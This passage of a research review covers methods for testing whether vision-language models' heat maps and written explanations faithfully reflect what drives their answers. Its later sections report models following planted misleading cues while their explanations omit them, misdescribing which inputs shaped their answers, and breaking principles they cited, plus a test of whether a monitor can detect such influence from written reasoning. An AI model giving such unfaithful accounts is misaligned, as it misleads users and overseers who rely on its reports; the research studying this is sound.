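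Das and colleagues shrank all the maps to 14 × 14, ranked the positions in each map and correlated the rankings. The last column leaves out questions for which people looked mainly at the centre of the image.

| Map compared with a human map | All questions | Without centre-focused questions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention of SAN, a 2015 model | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Attention of HieCoAtt, a 2016 model | 0.264 | 0.114 |
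| Prediction of where people look when given no question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| A patch in the centre of every image | 0.458 | – |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | – |

A patch in the centre of the image agreed with people far better than either model's attention did, although it contains no information about the question or the model. Evaluations that report agreement with people should include this baseline.

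A more basic problem is that agreement measures plausibility, since the score does not depend on how the model used the highlighted regions. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* similarly objects that networks often make decisions through different mechanisms than people do.

Agreement also depends on how the map is made. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) combines attention with gradients across the layers of a vision-language model and all the words of its reply. Its rank correlation with VQA-HAT was over 46% higher than those of earlier methods. GLIMPSE doesn't retrain the model, so the improvement can't come from a change in where the model looks.

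Agreement with the human maps doesn't identify wrong answers either. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) compared one model's attention maps with the human maps. The average correlation was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong.

### Hiding what the map highlights

Removal tests work much as they do for agents. An evaluator hides the highlighted region, ideally trying more than one kind of replacement, and checks whether the answer or its probability changes. With a model like UpDn, the evaluator can instead leave an object out of the list.

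Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with the effects of hiding patches of 2,510 images and found a rank correlation of 0.254, higher than for the older methods they tried. They ran this test on an image classifier, not on the VQA models in the same paper, so it is weak evidence about how well Grad-CAM explains VQA models.

Vision-language models complicate removal tests because their replies can be several words long. Suppose a model says that Leonardo da Vinci painted a picture. Blurring the picture may make the first part of "Leonardo" much less likely, but once that part is there, the rest of the name follows almost automatically. An average over the whole reply would hide most of the effect. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* therefore calculates, for each token (a word or part of a word):

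image effect = log(probability with the image) − log(probability with a blurred image)

The method keeps only the tokens with a large effect, then searches for a map whose highlighted regions lower those tokens' probability when blurred and restore it when revealed. On LLaVA-1.5 and the MMVP benchmark, it scored 0.366 for deletion, where lower is better, and 0.811 for insertion, where higher is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.679 and 0.441. The comparison is a little unfair because the search optimises almost the same quantities that the test measures. The closest competing method scored nearly as well, at 0.401 and 0.805.

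The same measure can identify answers that barely depend on the image, which leave little for a heat map to explain. Blurring the entire image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30% for a quarter of the MMVP questions. For Cambrian, a model with several image networks, this happened on 3.3% of the questions. A heat map for such an answer would still have bright regions, so this check should come first.

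Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, rank image patches and prompt words together. They found that existing methods rank text such as the answer options far above the relevant patches. This is partly because current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so the image can affect the answer through many intermediate words. In one example, a patch showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 patches by its direct effect on the answer, 51st by its effect along the strongest route through the reasoning, and 2nd by its total effect along all the routes.

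Their method, VTRACE, then sets the balance between image and text by removing each. Suppose masking the image lowers the log-probability of the reply by 2, masking the prompt lowers it by 3, and masking both lowers it by 6. The extra 1 comes from image and text working together, and VTRACE splits it equally:

image = (2 + 6 − 3) / 2 = 2.5

text = (3 + 6 − 2) / 2 = 3.5

The image patches then receive 2.5 / 6, or 42%, of the total score. With Qwen3-VL-8B on the MMStar benchmark, VTRACE scored 0.581 for insertion and 0.180 for deletion, compared with 0.554 and 0.204 for the best earlier method. The balancing step uses removal, so it might give VTRACE an advantage in a removal test. But it can't change how the patches rank against each other, and VTRACE also led when the test ranked only patches, scoring 0.600 for insertion compared with 0.563.

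These scores measure the probability of the entire reply, including its reasoning. A patch that determines one crucial word could therefore affect the score less than a patch that slightly affects many unimportant words.

### Does the model need the relevant objects?

A removal test can show that a map is faithful when the model relies on something silly. Grounding measures test the model instead, by asking whether it relies on the objects that matter for the question. Reich and colleagues run the model three times: with all the objects in the image, with only the relevant ones, and with only the others. An answer counts as grounded if

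answer(all) = answer(relevant only) and answer(all) ≠ answer(others only)

Their measure, Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding (FPVG), is the share of questions that meet both conditions. Here is an invented example with five questions:

| Question | Correct answer | All objects | Relevant only | Others only | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the umbrella? | Red | Red | Red | Blue | Yes |
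| What is the man holding? | Racket | Bat | Bat | Ball | Yes |
| Is it raining? | No | No | No | No | No |
| What sport is this? | Tennis | Tennis | Tennis | Tennis | No |
| What is on the table? | Cup | Cup | Plate | Bowl | No |

The model gets four of the five right, for an accuracy of 80%, but its FPVG is 2 / 5 = 40%. One of its two grounded answers is wrong, because it used the object in the man's hand but misidentified it. One answer, or 20%, is both right and grounded. The second condition rules out the answers about rain and tennis as grounded, because they stay the same without the relevant objects.

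Reich and colleagues measured FPVG on GQA, which has automatically generated labels for the relevant objects. The table gives four of their results as percentages. VinVL is a newer object detector than the one they used for most models.

| Model | Accuracy, all objects | Accuracy, others only | FPVG |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 58.0 | 44.3 | 25.4 |
| UpDn with VinVL | 64.8 | 43.0 | 33.2 |
| OSCAR+ with VinVL | 70.0 | 50.2 | 26.4 |
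| VLR, designed for grounding | 57.4 | 36.0 | 36.2 |

OSCAR+ was the most accurate model, but it still answered half of the questions correctly without the relevant objects. Changing the detector raised UpDn's FPVG by almost eight points (first two rows), so a fair comparison between models requires the same detector.

The labels can be incomplete. If only one player is marked as relevant to a question about the colour of a football shirt, the model can still get the colour from teammates after that player is removed. Yes-or-no questions are also a problem, because a model that correctly answers "no" when asked if an umbrella is red may reasonably answer "no" again when the umbrella is gone. FPVG would then count the first answer as ungrounded.

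FPVG also ignores changes in probability that don't alter the answer. If the probability of "red" falls from 0.95 to 0.55 when only the relevant objects remain, the other objects clearly mattered, but the first condition is still met. Two older measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, use the probabilities directly. Sufficiency is the fall in probability when only the relevant objects remain, here 0.40, and comprehensiveness is the fall when only the other objects remain. Reich and colleagues prefer FPVG because it requires each question to meet both conditions, whereas the older measures can both have good averages even if the questions that score well on one score poorly on the other. Reporting all three would be more informative.

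As a check, they tested whether three explanation methods ranked the relevant objects higher for grounded answers than for the rest. All three did, but how highly they ranked those objects varied. For the same grounded answers from UpDn, the top-ranked objects matched the relevant ones 60.9% of the time using attention, 29.8% using leaving out one object at a time, and 10.4% using Grad-CAM. Someone with only one of these maps could have drawn very different conclusions about the model depending on which map it was.

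Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, measured grounding in 40 open vision-language models by editing photographs. They erased an object, left the things that usually appear with it, and asked whether the object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited photograph:

reliance on the scene = error for the erased object − error for the unrelated object

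If a model wrongly reports an erased keyboard 40% of the time and an unrelated giraffe 10% of the time, its reliance is 30 percentage points. Subtracting the giraffe rate accounts for models that answer "yes" to everything or react to traces of the edit. A similar test used images with misleading words pasted onto them. Reliance on those words predicted which models real stickers would fool, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on nine models not used to design the score. The method only covers yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, so it provides little evidence about colours, actions or counting.

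### Training models to look where people look

If models look in the wrong places, training them on maps of human attention might help. Selvaraju and colleagues (2019) did this with a method called HINT, which ranks the regions of an image by human attention and by the gradients for the correct answer, then penalises the model for every pair of regions that the two rankings order differently. They had human maps for about 6% of the training questions.

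Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on VQA-CP, a dataset whose common answers differ between training and testing. For example, the usual answer to "What sport...?" might be tennis in training and volleyball in the test, so a model that ignores the image does badly. HINT raised UpDn's accuracy from 39.49% to 46.73%. Applying the same penalty to attention weights instead of gradients had no benefit. They concluded that HINT had made the model rely on the right regions.

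Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with maps that made no sense. Some were random, and others were human maps with the values reversed, so that the least relevant regions scored highest. They also tried a method that uses no maps and penalises the model for any answer, right or wrong, on 1% of the training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

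| Training | VQA-CP test | VQA-CP training data | Ordinary VQA test |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn without maps | 40.1 | 84.0 | 64.4 |
| HINT with human maps | 48.2 | 73.9 | 61.3 |
| HINT with reversed maps | 48.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |
| HINT with random maps | 48.1 | 72.0 | 59.5 |
| Penalty on every answer | 48.9 | 78.0 | 62.6 |

Human maps were no better than random ones on the VQA-CP test. Shrestha and colleagues argue that all of these methods work by making the model less likely to favor answers that were common in training. This explains why accuracy fell on the training data and on the ordinary test, where the same answers are common. Selvaraju and colleagues' results fit this explanation. HINT raised accuracy by 22 points on yes-or-no questions, slightly lowered it on questions about numbers, and raised it by only 3 points on other questions. A model that had learned to look in the right place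 should have improved more evenly across question types.

Higher accuracy on VQA-CP is therefore not evidence of better grounding. A claim about grounding needs a control model trained on random maps and a direct test of what the model relies on. Such tests suggest that human maps have a small effect. HINT's correct answers were better grounded with human maps than with the other maps, though Shrestha and colleagues counted 70% of them as improperly grounded. In Reich and colleagues' tests, HINT raised UpDn's FPVG by only 0.6 points, to 26.0%.

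Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, replied that human maps can help if training does more than align the model's importance scores with them. Their method also trains the model to answer from the important regions alone, to give low-confidence answers when those regions are missing, and to keep its answer when other regions change. It raised UpDn's FPVG from 25.4% to 32.6%, probably in part because the first two of these objectives closely resemble the FPVG test. But accuracy also rose, from 30.8% to 33.4%, on a version of GQA in which the common answers change.

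Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, object that many of these evaluations were unfair to grounding methods. The features from an object detector often lack the relevant information, so training a model to rely on them can't help much. The methods worked better once Reich and Schultz corrected for this.

Grounding and accuracy seem to be related. Based on the ratios of right to wrong answers that Reich and colleagues report, UpDn was right on about 44% of grounded questions and 30% of the others when the common answers changed. When the common answers stayed the same, the figures were 57% and 53%. Grounded questions may be easier, so this doesn't prove that better grounding would prevent the errors.

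### Better maps without better behaviour

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested the VisFIS training methods on image classifiers, where they could control what the models might rely on. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained ResNet18 and ViT-B/16 to name the clothing. They also added shortcuts that usually indicated the correct answer in training: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The task involved no questions, so the effect sizes may not carry over to VQA.

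Training on the clothing alone made the models most robust, raising accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average when the shortcut no longer matched the answer. It worked well for squares and backgrounds, which are separate from the clothing, and less well for tints. Methods that trained the heat map directly raised the share of the map on the clothing by up to 14 points, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Both accuracy gains are probably slightly overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its score on the same test.

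Neither kind of training reliably made the heat maps more faithful. When the background matched the answer 95% of the time, training ResNet18 on the clothing alone improved its accuracy and made it rely more on the clothing, but all six kinds of heat map became less faithful in a removal test. With the coloured square, a combination of the methods made ResNet18 more accurate and shifted its maps to the clothing, but the maps again became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues think the training changed the maps more than it changed the model, which still partly relied on the square. Before that training, a map that highlighted the square could be very faithful because the model relied on the square.

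## Testing whether a model's written explanation is faithful

A written explanation can include reasons that a heat map can't show, such as "nobody has an umbrella", and almost anyone can read it. But a fluent explanation that describes the image correctly can still be wrong about why the model gave its answer. Researchers first trained models to give the reasons a person would give, rather than their own.

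### Scoring explanations against human reasons

*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) presents VQA-X, a dataset of reasons people gave for answers to questions about images. According to *Attentive Explanations* (2017), a short early account of the project, annotators saw an image, a question and its answer, and wrote what should come after "because". VQA-X has 41,817 explanations for 32,886 question-answer pairs. It leaves out questions such as what colour a banana is, because people struggle to explain a colour.

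The model that Park and colleagues trained on this data uses one network to answer the question and a second to write a reason, given the image, question and answer. Training rewarded the second network for writing what a person would write, whether or not it described how the first network had reached its answer. The second network could also justify an answer that the first hadn't given. Its explanations scored 19.8 on BLEU-4, a measure of word overlap with human reasons, when it received the correct answers, and 19.5 when it received the first network's answers.

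Word overlap is a poor measure even of plausibility. In *e-ViL*, a benchmark that includes VQA-X, Kayser and colleagues (2021) give two good reasons for answering "yes" to "Is the girl happy?": she has a big smile on her face, or her team just scored a goal. These share hardly any words, but "Because she has a big frown on her face" would match the first almost perfectly. Kayser and colleagues also compared ten automatic measures with human ratings of 3,566 explanations. No measure's correlation with the ratings was above 0.44 on VQA-X, or above 0.14 on VCR, a harder dataset of film scenes.

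The benchmark therefore has three people answer each question themselves, then rate from 0 to 1 how well the model's explanation justifies its answer. On VQA-X, explanations from Park and colleagues' model averaged 65.4%, those from the best model averaged 71.5%, and those written by humans averaged 84.5%.

These ratings measure plausibility and can't show whether an explanation is faithful. One model, RVT, was given only a list of object labels about the image, yet its explanations had the second-highest average rating of the four models tested. Kayser and colleagues attributed this to its language model, GPT-2, which can write convincing text without much reference to the image. They left faithfulness to future work.

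The e-ViL benchmark also treats every explanation of a wrong answer as false. For example, a model might mistake a baseball bat for a racket and answer "tennis", "because he is holding a racket". That may be why it got the answer wrong, which a developer would want to know, but the explanation would get an overall e-ViL score of zero.

### Reasons written before or after the answer

Current vision-language models write both the answer and the explanation. The answer may or may not depend on reasoning the model writes first, but it can't depend on an explanation written afterwards.

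In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning that 18 models wrote before answering. They measured the probability of every answer option after each step and found that the models often favoured their final answer before the reasoning began or within the first few steps. They also cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer. On maths problems with diagrams, models trained to reason did steadily better the more of their reasoning they kept, while ordinary instruction-tuned models changed little. Much of what the instruction-tuned models wrote therefore probably had little effect on their answers.

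Nobody has a record of a model's true reasons to check its explanation against. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) adds that gradient-based methods are impractical for many language models, because the models are too large or their owners restrict access to them. Most tests therefore rely on counterfactuals.

### Editing the reason out of the image

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, apply the idea behind claim testing for agents to photographs:

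1. Ask the model a question about an image, then ask which visual feature led to its answer.
2. Have a language model pick out each visual concept in the explanation and write an instruction for changing it.
3. Have an image-editing model make that change and leave the rest of the picture alone.
4. Ask the original question about the edited image, and ask for a new explanation.
5. Have a judge, also a language model, give 1 or 0 for whether the new answer fits the change, and 1 or 0 for whether the new explanation reflects it. Multiply the two, then average over all the concepts.

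One of their edits turns a yellow traffic light green. In an invented version of that test, the question is what the driver should do, and the model answers "slow down" because the light is yellow. Here are four possible results after the edit:

| New answer | New explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | The light is green | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Keep going | The light is yellow | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Slow down | The light is green, but someone is crossing | 0 × 1 = 0 |
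| Slow down | The light is yellow | 0 × 0 = 0 |

Ding and colleagues ran the test on 120 pairs of images and questions from OK-VQA, a dataset whose questions require outside knowledge.

| Model | Answer fits the change | Explanation reflects the change | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.599 | 0.503 | 0.435 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.504 |
| InternVL3 14B | 0.604 | 0.652 | 0.556 |
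| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.674 |

The score depends heavily on the language model that extracts the concepts and judges the results, so Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 0.674 doesn't mean that a third of its explanations were false. When Qwen3-235B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles, the score fell to 0.555, a drop as large as Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead over the next-best model. Ding and colleagues recommend using the more powerful language model, but a higher score isn't evidence that its judgements are more accurate. People would have to check a sample of them to find out.

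Changing the image editor made much less difference, but poor edits could still distort the results. The judge compares texts, including the editing instruction. If the editor failed to change the yellow light, the judge would still look for a new answer and mark down a model that had described the picture correctly. An edit can also change too much. One example that Ding and colleagues give the instruction-writing model turns a male firefighter with a hose into a woman with a cello.

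The third row of the traffic-light table shows another problem. The model may have had two good reasons to slow down, each enough by itself. Another of Ding and colleagues' examples replaces a doctor's stethoscope with headphones. If the man still has a white coat, a model may reasonably answer "doctor" again, even though the stethoscope contributed to its original answer. An evaluator can test for this by removing the coat alone, the stethoscope alone, and then both. If the answer changes only when both are gone, either one was enough to produce it.

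False explanations can also pass. A model that describes each new image accurately will get full marks even if its first explanation didn't give the real reason for its first answer, so the test favours models that recognise images accurately. Editing an object that the explanation didn't mention and subtracting the effect of that edit would help.

Some changes may also be random. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is not conclusive, because a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. Asking about the unedited image several times would show how often this happens.

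### Taking away the image or the text

Missing-input tests remove a whole input instead of editing an image. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tests GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. In one task, the models name a film's genres from its plot summary and poster.

To test a model's predictions about its own answers, the researchers first give it only the plot. The model names the genres, predicts what it would answer if it also had the poster, and states whether the plot is sufficient. The researchers then give it both and compare the answers. They also run the test starting with the poster.

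To test a model's explanation of an answer it has already given, researchers give it both inputs and ask what it would have answered from each one alone. They then run the model on each input separately to check its predictions.

The table shows how often the models predicted that the missing input would change their answer, and how often it did. Each figure is the median over 20 combinations of model and missing input.

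| Task | Inputs | Predicted changes | Actual changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres (300 films) | Plot and poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Whether a function is even or odd | The same function as text and as an image | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow through a network | The same network as text and as an image | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions (55) | Two sets of three camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |

Actual changes outnumbered predicted ones in 78 of the 80 combinations. In the other two, the missing input changed nothing.

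This comparison is weaker evidence against the models than it appears, because they had to name a single answer. If a model assigns a 30% probability to keeping its answer after seeing the poster, and spreads the other 70% thinly over many combinations of genres, its best guess is still its current answer, even though the answer is more likely to change than not.

The question about sufficiency is fairer. For the typical combination, models called the input insufficient for only 11.6% of films. When they did, the answer changed 77.6% of the time. But for 86.1% of the answers that changed, they had not called the input insufficient. On the function and network tasks, calling one input sufficient was reasonable, since the text and the image carry the same information. The answers changed because the models read the two differently.

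The models' explanations of their past answers were also inaccurate, even though they required no prediction. When both the plot and the poster were available, the explanations implied that neither alone would have produced the answer for 14.3% of films, but the true figure was 38.0%. They attributed the answer to the plot alone for 48.8% of films, compared with a true figure of 25.5%.

On the driving questions, when a model's explanation attributed its answer to just one set of cameras, that set was the one showing the evidence 97.3% of the time. The set that reproduced the model's answer when used alone was the one showing the evidence 86.9% of the time. A model may identify where the evidence is without basing its answer on it, so the explanations' accuracy here is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

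Prompts and scoring rules affect the figures. The main scoring rule counts adding one genre to a list of three as a change, but 62.9% of answers still changed under a looser rule. Asking for a self-report can alter the answer, so Javadov and colleagues repeated the comparison with matching prompts. Depending on the prompt, 60.6% or 71.0% of film answers changed. Their standard prompt includes a line saying that repeating the answer is normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that line for two of the models raised predicted changes on films from 10.3% to 32.0%. The gap between predicted and actual changes remained, but the standard wording alone would have overstated it.

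### Adding a misleading cue

Editing tests can check only the reasons an explanation gives. To test whether an explanation leaves a reason out, researchers give the model a new reason to choose a particular answer. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) start with questions a model answers correctly. They then add a cue that suggests a wrong answer, either in the text or as marks on the image, without hiding the evidence for the right one. If the model switches to the suggested answer, a judge model checks whether its explanation mentions the cue.

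In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered that an eight-sided shape was purple. When a text hint suggested red, it answered "red" without mentioning the hint. Marks on the image had the same effect. The table shows the results for four open models on pictures of coloured shapes. "Silent" means the model chose the suggested wrong answer without mentioning any cue.

| Model | Scenes | Wrong with image cue | Of those, silent | Wrong with image and text cues | Of those, silent |
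|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 | 40 | 49 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 | 2 | 24 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 | 4 | 33 | 0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 | 7 | 16 | 11 |

Adding the text cue cut Qwen2.5-VL's silent errors from 40 to 6, but the model was wrong more often. Silent errors fell because more of its explanations mentioned the cues, so the lower count doesn't show that the model became safer or better at resisting the cues.

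Rahimiakbar and colleagues found a similar result when they told the model to give its visual evidence and mention any suggestions. On 40 scenes with shapes, silent errors fell from 6 to 0, but 39 answers were still wrong. On 65 recoloured photographs, the share of wrong answers rose from 83.1% to 95.4%.

When both cues were present, Qwen2.5-VL made 49 errors, and its explanations for 35 of them mentioned only the text. Rahimiakbar and colleagues warn that a single score for whether an explanation mentions any cue can hide this omission. But as with the doctor's coat and stethoscope, both cues pointed to the same answer, so the text may have been enough by itself. If it was, an explanation that left out the marks was not false. The marks alone misled the model in 44 of the 50 scenes, but that doesn't show what they contributed when the text was also present.

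An explanation can mention a cue without admitting that it influenced the answer. For example, "The hint suggests red, but I can see that the shape is red" mentions the hint but denies that it mattered. The judge model detected mentions accurately, matching the final human labels on 54 of 55 image cues and 58 of 58 text cues, but it did not record whether the explanation accepted or rejected the cue.

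A model may also choose the suggested answer by chance. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues handle this by sampling ten answers with the hint and ten without:

effect of hint = share choosing the hinted answer with the hint − share choosing it without the hint

If a model gives the hinted answer 70% of the time with the hint and 10% of the time without it, the hint accounts for 60 percentage points. The model would probably have given some of the hinted answers anyway, so its explanations of those answers need not mention the hint.

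They also tested whether another model could detect the influence of a hint from the written reasoning. The problems appeared entirely within images, so the hint was the only useful text. The detector did fairly well with Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a model trained to reason, when it was told that there might be a hint. It did worse when it was asked only whether text or image had driven the answer, because the long reasoning made the hinted answer look as if it came from the diagram. This second question was easier with ordinary Qwen2.5-VL models, because their reasoning often visibly contradicted the image. Someone monitoring a deployed model usually won't know what cue to look for, so the second question is more realistic. *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (Moll, Graf and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of testing to questions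 about chest X-rays.

### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) compares the inputs that affect a model's answer with those that affect its explanation. Its measure, CC-SHAP, uses SHAP to estimate how much each word and image patch contributes to the answer. It does the same for every token of the explanation, averages the results, and compares the two sets of contributions. A score of 1 means the two sets are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

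The tests covered four models with 7 billion parameters each: BakLLaVA, two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, and mPLUG-Owl3. Most tests used 100 random examples per dataset. When the models had to choose whether a caption fitted an image, CC-SHAP scores were generally negative for the first three and positive for mPLUG-Owl3, the newest. On open questions from the VQA dataset, three of the four models had positive scores.

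Parcalabescu and Frank also added up the contributions from text and from the image. On the VQA questions, text accounted for 85% to 97% of the contributions to the answer. Its share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points when the models wrote explanations. They ask why a model that hardly needs the image to answer should use the image more to explain a decision it has already made.

A model may use the image more for its explanation than for its answer even when the explanation is faithful, though the difference is a reasonable cause for suspicion. Writing "the sky is blue" takes more detail from the image than writing "no", even if the blue sky was the reason for the "no". A high text share is also less surprising than it sounds, because the model can't answer a question without its words.

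A high CC-SHAP score doesn't prove faithfulness either. Take the model that answers "no" to "Is it raining?" for almost any photograph. If it also writes "nobody has an umbrella" regardless of the photograph, the question drives both the answer and the explanation, so the two are consistent even though the explanation is unfaithful. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency, and apply the same label to tests that only compare outputs before and after an edit. By that standard, the editing, missing-input and cue tests all measure consistency. They can refute an explanation but can't prove that it describes the model's internal process.

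Parcalabescu and Frank also ran several older edit-based tests on three of the models. On open questions, the scores were often 0% or 100%. Some of these tests count a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness and others count it as a sign of unfaithfulness, so a model that rewords its answer after any edit could score 100% on some and 0% on others. In one example, a model first answered that a horse was "on the sidewalk" and, after an edit, that it was at a "city intersection". Both could be right, and it is unclear whether the answer had really changed. The tests gave more sensible results on multiple-choice questions.

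### Evidence that self-explanations are informative

Researchers disagree about how much these failures matter. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and dataset, and concluded that such explanations can't be trusted in general. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models how much of an object must be coloured before it counts as that colour. The models systematically broke their own stated rules, while people followed theirs.

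Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They argue that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Another language model, the observer, then predicts its decision about a second patient who differs in one or two features, such as age. The observer does this with and without the explanation, and the score is the share of its errors that the explanation removes:

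normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Asking about a different patient limits leakage.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. By subject, the gains ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

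Some explanations misled observers: in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

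The main tests used written descriptions of patients, employees and dilemmas, with no images, so they can't establish whether explanations of visual answers are faithful. Their results are also consistent with the failures above. Even with the best gain, almost two-thirds of the observers' errors remain, and an explanation can describe how a model usually weighs age and blood pressure but leave out a planted hint.

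Mayne and colleagues criticise cue tests because newer models follow cues less often, which leaves little to measure. The image results only partly support this. In Rahimiakbar and colleagues' tests of commercial models, a version of GPT-6 never followed the misleading cues on 48 recoloured photographs, but on 22 questions about art style and visual similarity, it followed the cues 19 times and never mentioned them.

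To test where the predictive value comes from, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other families had even smaller drops. So explanations from models with no access to the original model's workings provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining advantage of a model's own explanations was small but consistent across all five families, and they take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves. That seems fair, though most of the benefit apparently comes from reasoning that many models share.

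Their method could be extended to images. VQA-X includes pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers. An observer could read a model's explanation for one image and predict the model's answer for the other. An observer who can see the second image may just answer the question correctly, so the informative cases would be those the model gets wrong. The study would also need explanations from other models as a comparison, to separate what an explanation reveals about the model that wrote it from what any good explanation of the picture would provide.

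## Measuring whether explanations help people judge a model's answers

Someone who uses a VQA model has to decide whether to believe each answer. Researchers have tested whether heat maps, edited pictures, written reasons and quality scores help with this decision. Their results seem to conflict, partly because participants saw different things. In the studies from 2018 to 2021, participants saw a picture and predicted how the model would do before they saw its answer. In later studies, they saw the answer, sometimes without the picture.

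### Seven questions and 50 practice items

Chandrasekaran and colleagues recruited 280 online workers for their 2018 study. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. Each worker saw one question, such as "What room is this?", paired with 100 pictures. The first 50 were practice, and the feedback groups saw the result after each one. Only the last 50 counted toward the scores, and nobody received feedback on those.

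| Task | No feedback | Feedback | Gain in points | Simple strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the model be right? | 62.66% | 75.75% | 13.09 | 58.29% (always predict "right") |
| What will it answer? | 21.27% | 51.11% | 29.84 | 31.43% (its most popular answer to that question) |

The second gain is larger partly because people without feedback had little idea which of 1,000 answers the model tended to use. But people with feedback also beat the simple strategy by almost 20 points, so they had learned more than just which answer was most popular. For "What time is it?", for example, they learned that the model replies with words like "daytime" rather than clock times.

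Confidence bars, attention maps and Grad-CAM made no significant difference, whether people saw them throughout, only during practice, or only in the test without any feedback. But the study could have missed a modest benefit because each task had at least seven conditions, so an even split would give no more than 20 people in each.

People also had far less information than the network that predicted failures with 81% accuracy. They saw five unlabeled confidence bars, while the network received all 1,000 probabilities, each tied to a particular answer. Labeling the bars would have spoiled the task, because anyone who can see both the picture and the likely answer can check the answer directly. The result for the bars is therefore weak evidence about whether people could use a fuller report of the model's confidence.

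For Grad-CAM, however, a network given the question and the map predicted failures with 73.14% accuracy, compared with 65% for a network given the question and the image. The maps apparently contained some information about failures that people didn't extract. But the networks were trained on two-thirds of a large dataset, while people had at most 50 examples. People who had only feedback also did slightly better than the Grad-CAM network, so the maps may have added little to what people already knew.

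When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

### Thousands of different questions

Two years later, Alipour and colleagues got a more positive result with 90 people in six groups of 15. A control group saw no explanations. Each of the other five groups saw either attention maps; object-level maps; labelled boxes with a diagram of how the objects relate and a short text; attention maps they could redraw; or all of these. In an hour-long session, people predicted whether the model would be right, then saw the correct answer and the model's top five answers with their probabilities. They completed 10,513 trials in total.

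Overall, people in the explanation groups predicted more accurately than the control group. The difference was significant when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061).

| | Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Alipour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 2016 design, 1,000 possible answers | 2017 design, 3,000 possible answers |
| Questions | 7, including yes-or-no and counting questions | 3,969 question-image pairs, without yes-or-no or counting questions |
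| Feedback | On 50 practice items, for some groups | After every prediction, for everyone |
| Control | No explanation, with and without feedback | No explanation, with feedback |
| Results | Averaged over all the model's answers | Separate for right and wrong answers |

The choice of questions is probably the main reason for the disagreement. Someone who sees "Is it raining?" 50 times soon learns that the model nearly always answers "no", and a heat map can't add much. When each trial has a new question, people have fewer such patterns to learn, so an explanation could help more. Testing this would require running both sets of questions on the same model.

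Averaging may also have hidden an effect in the 2018 study, if explanations made people better at spotting the model's mistakes but too doubtful of its right answers.

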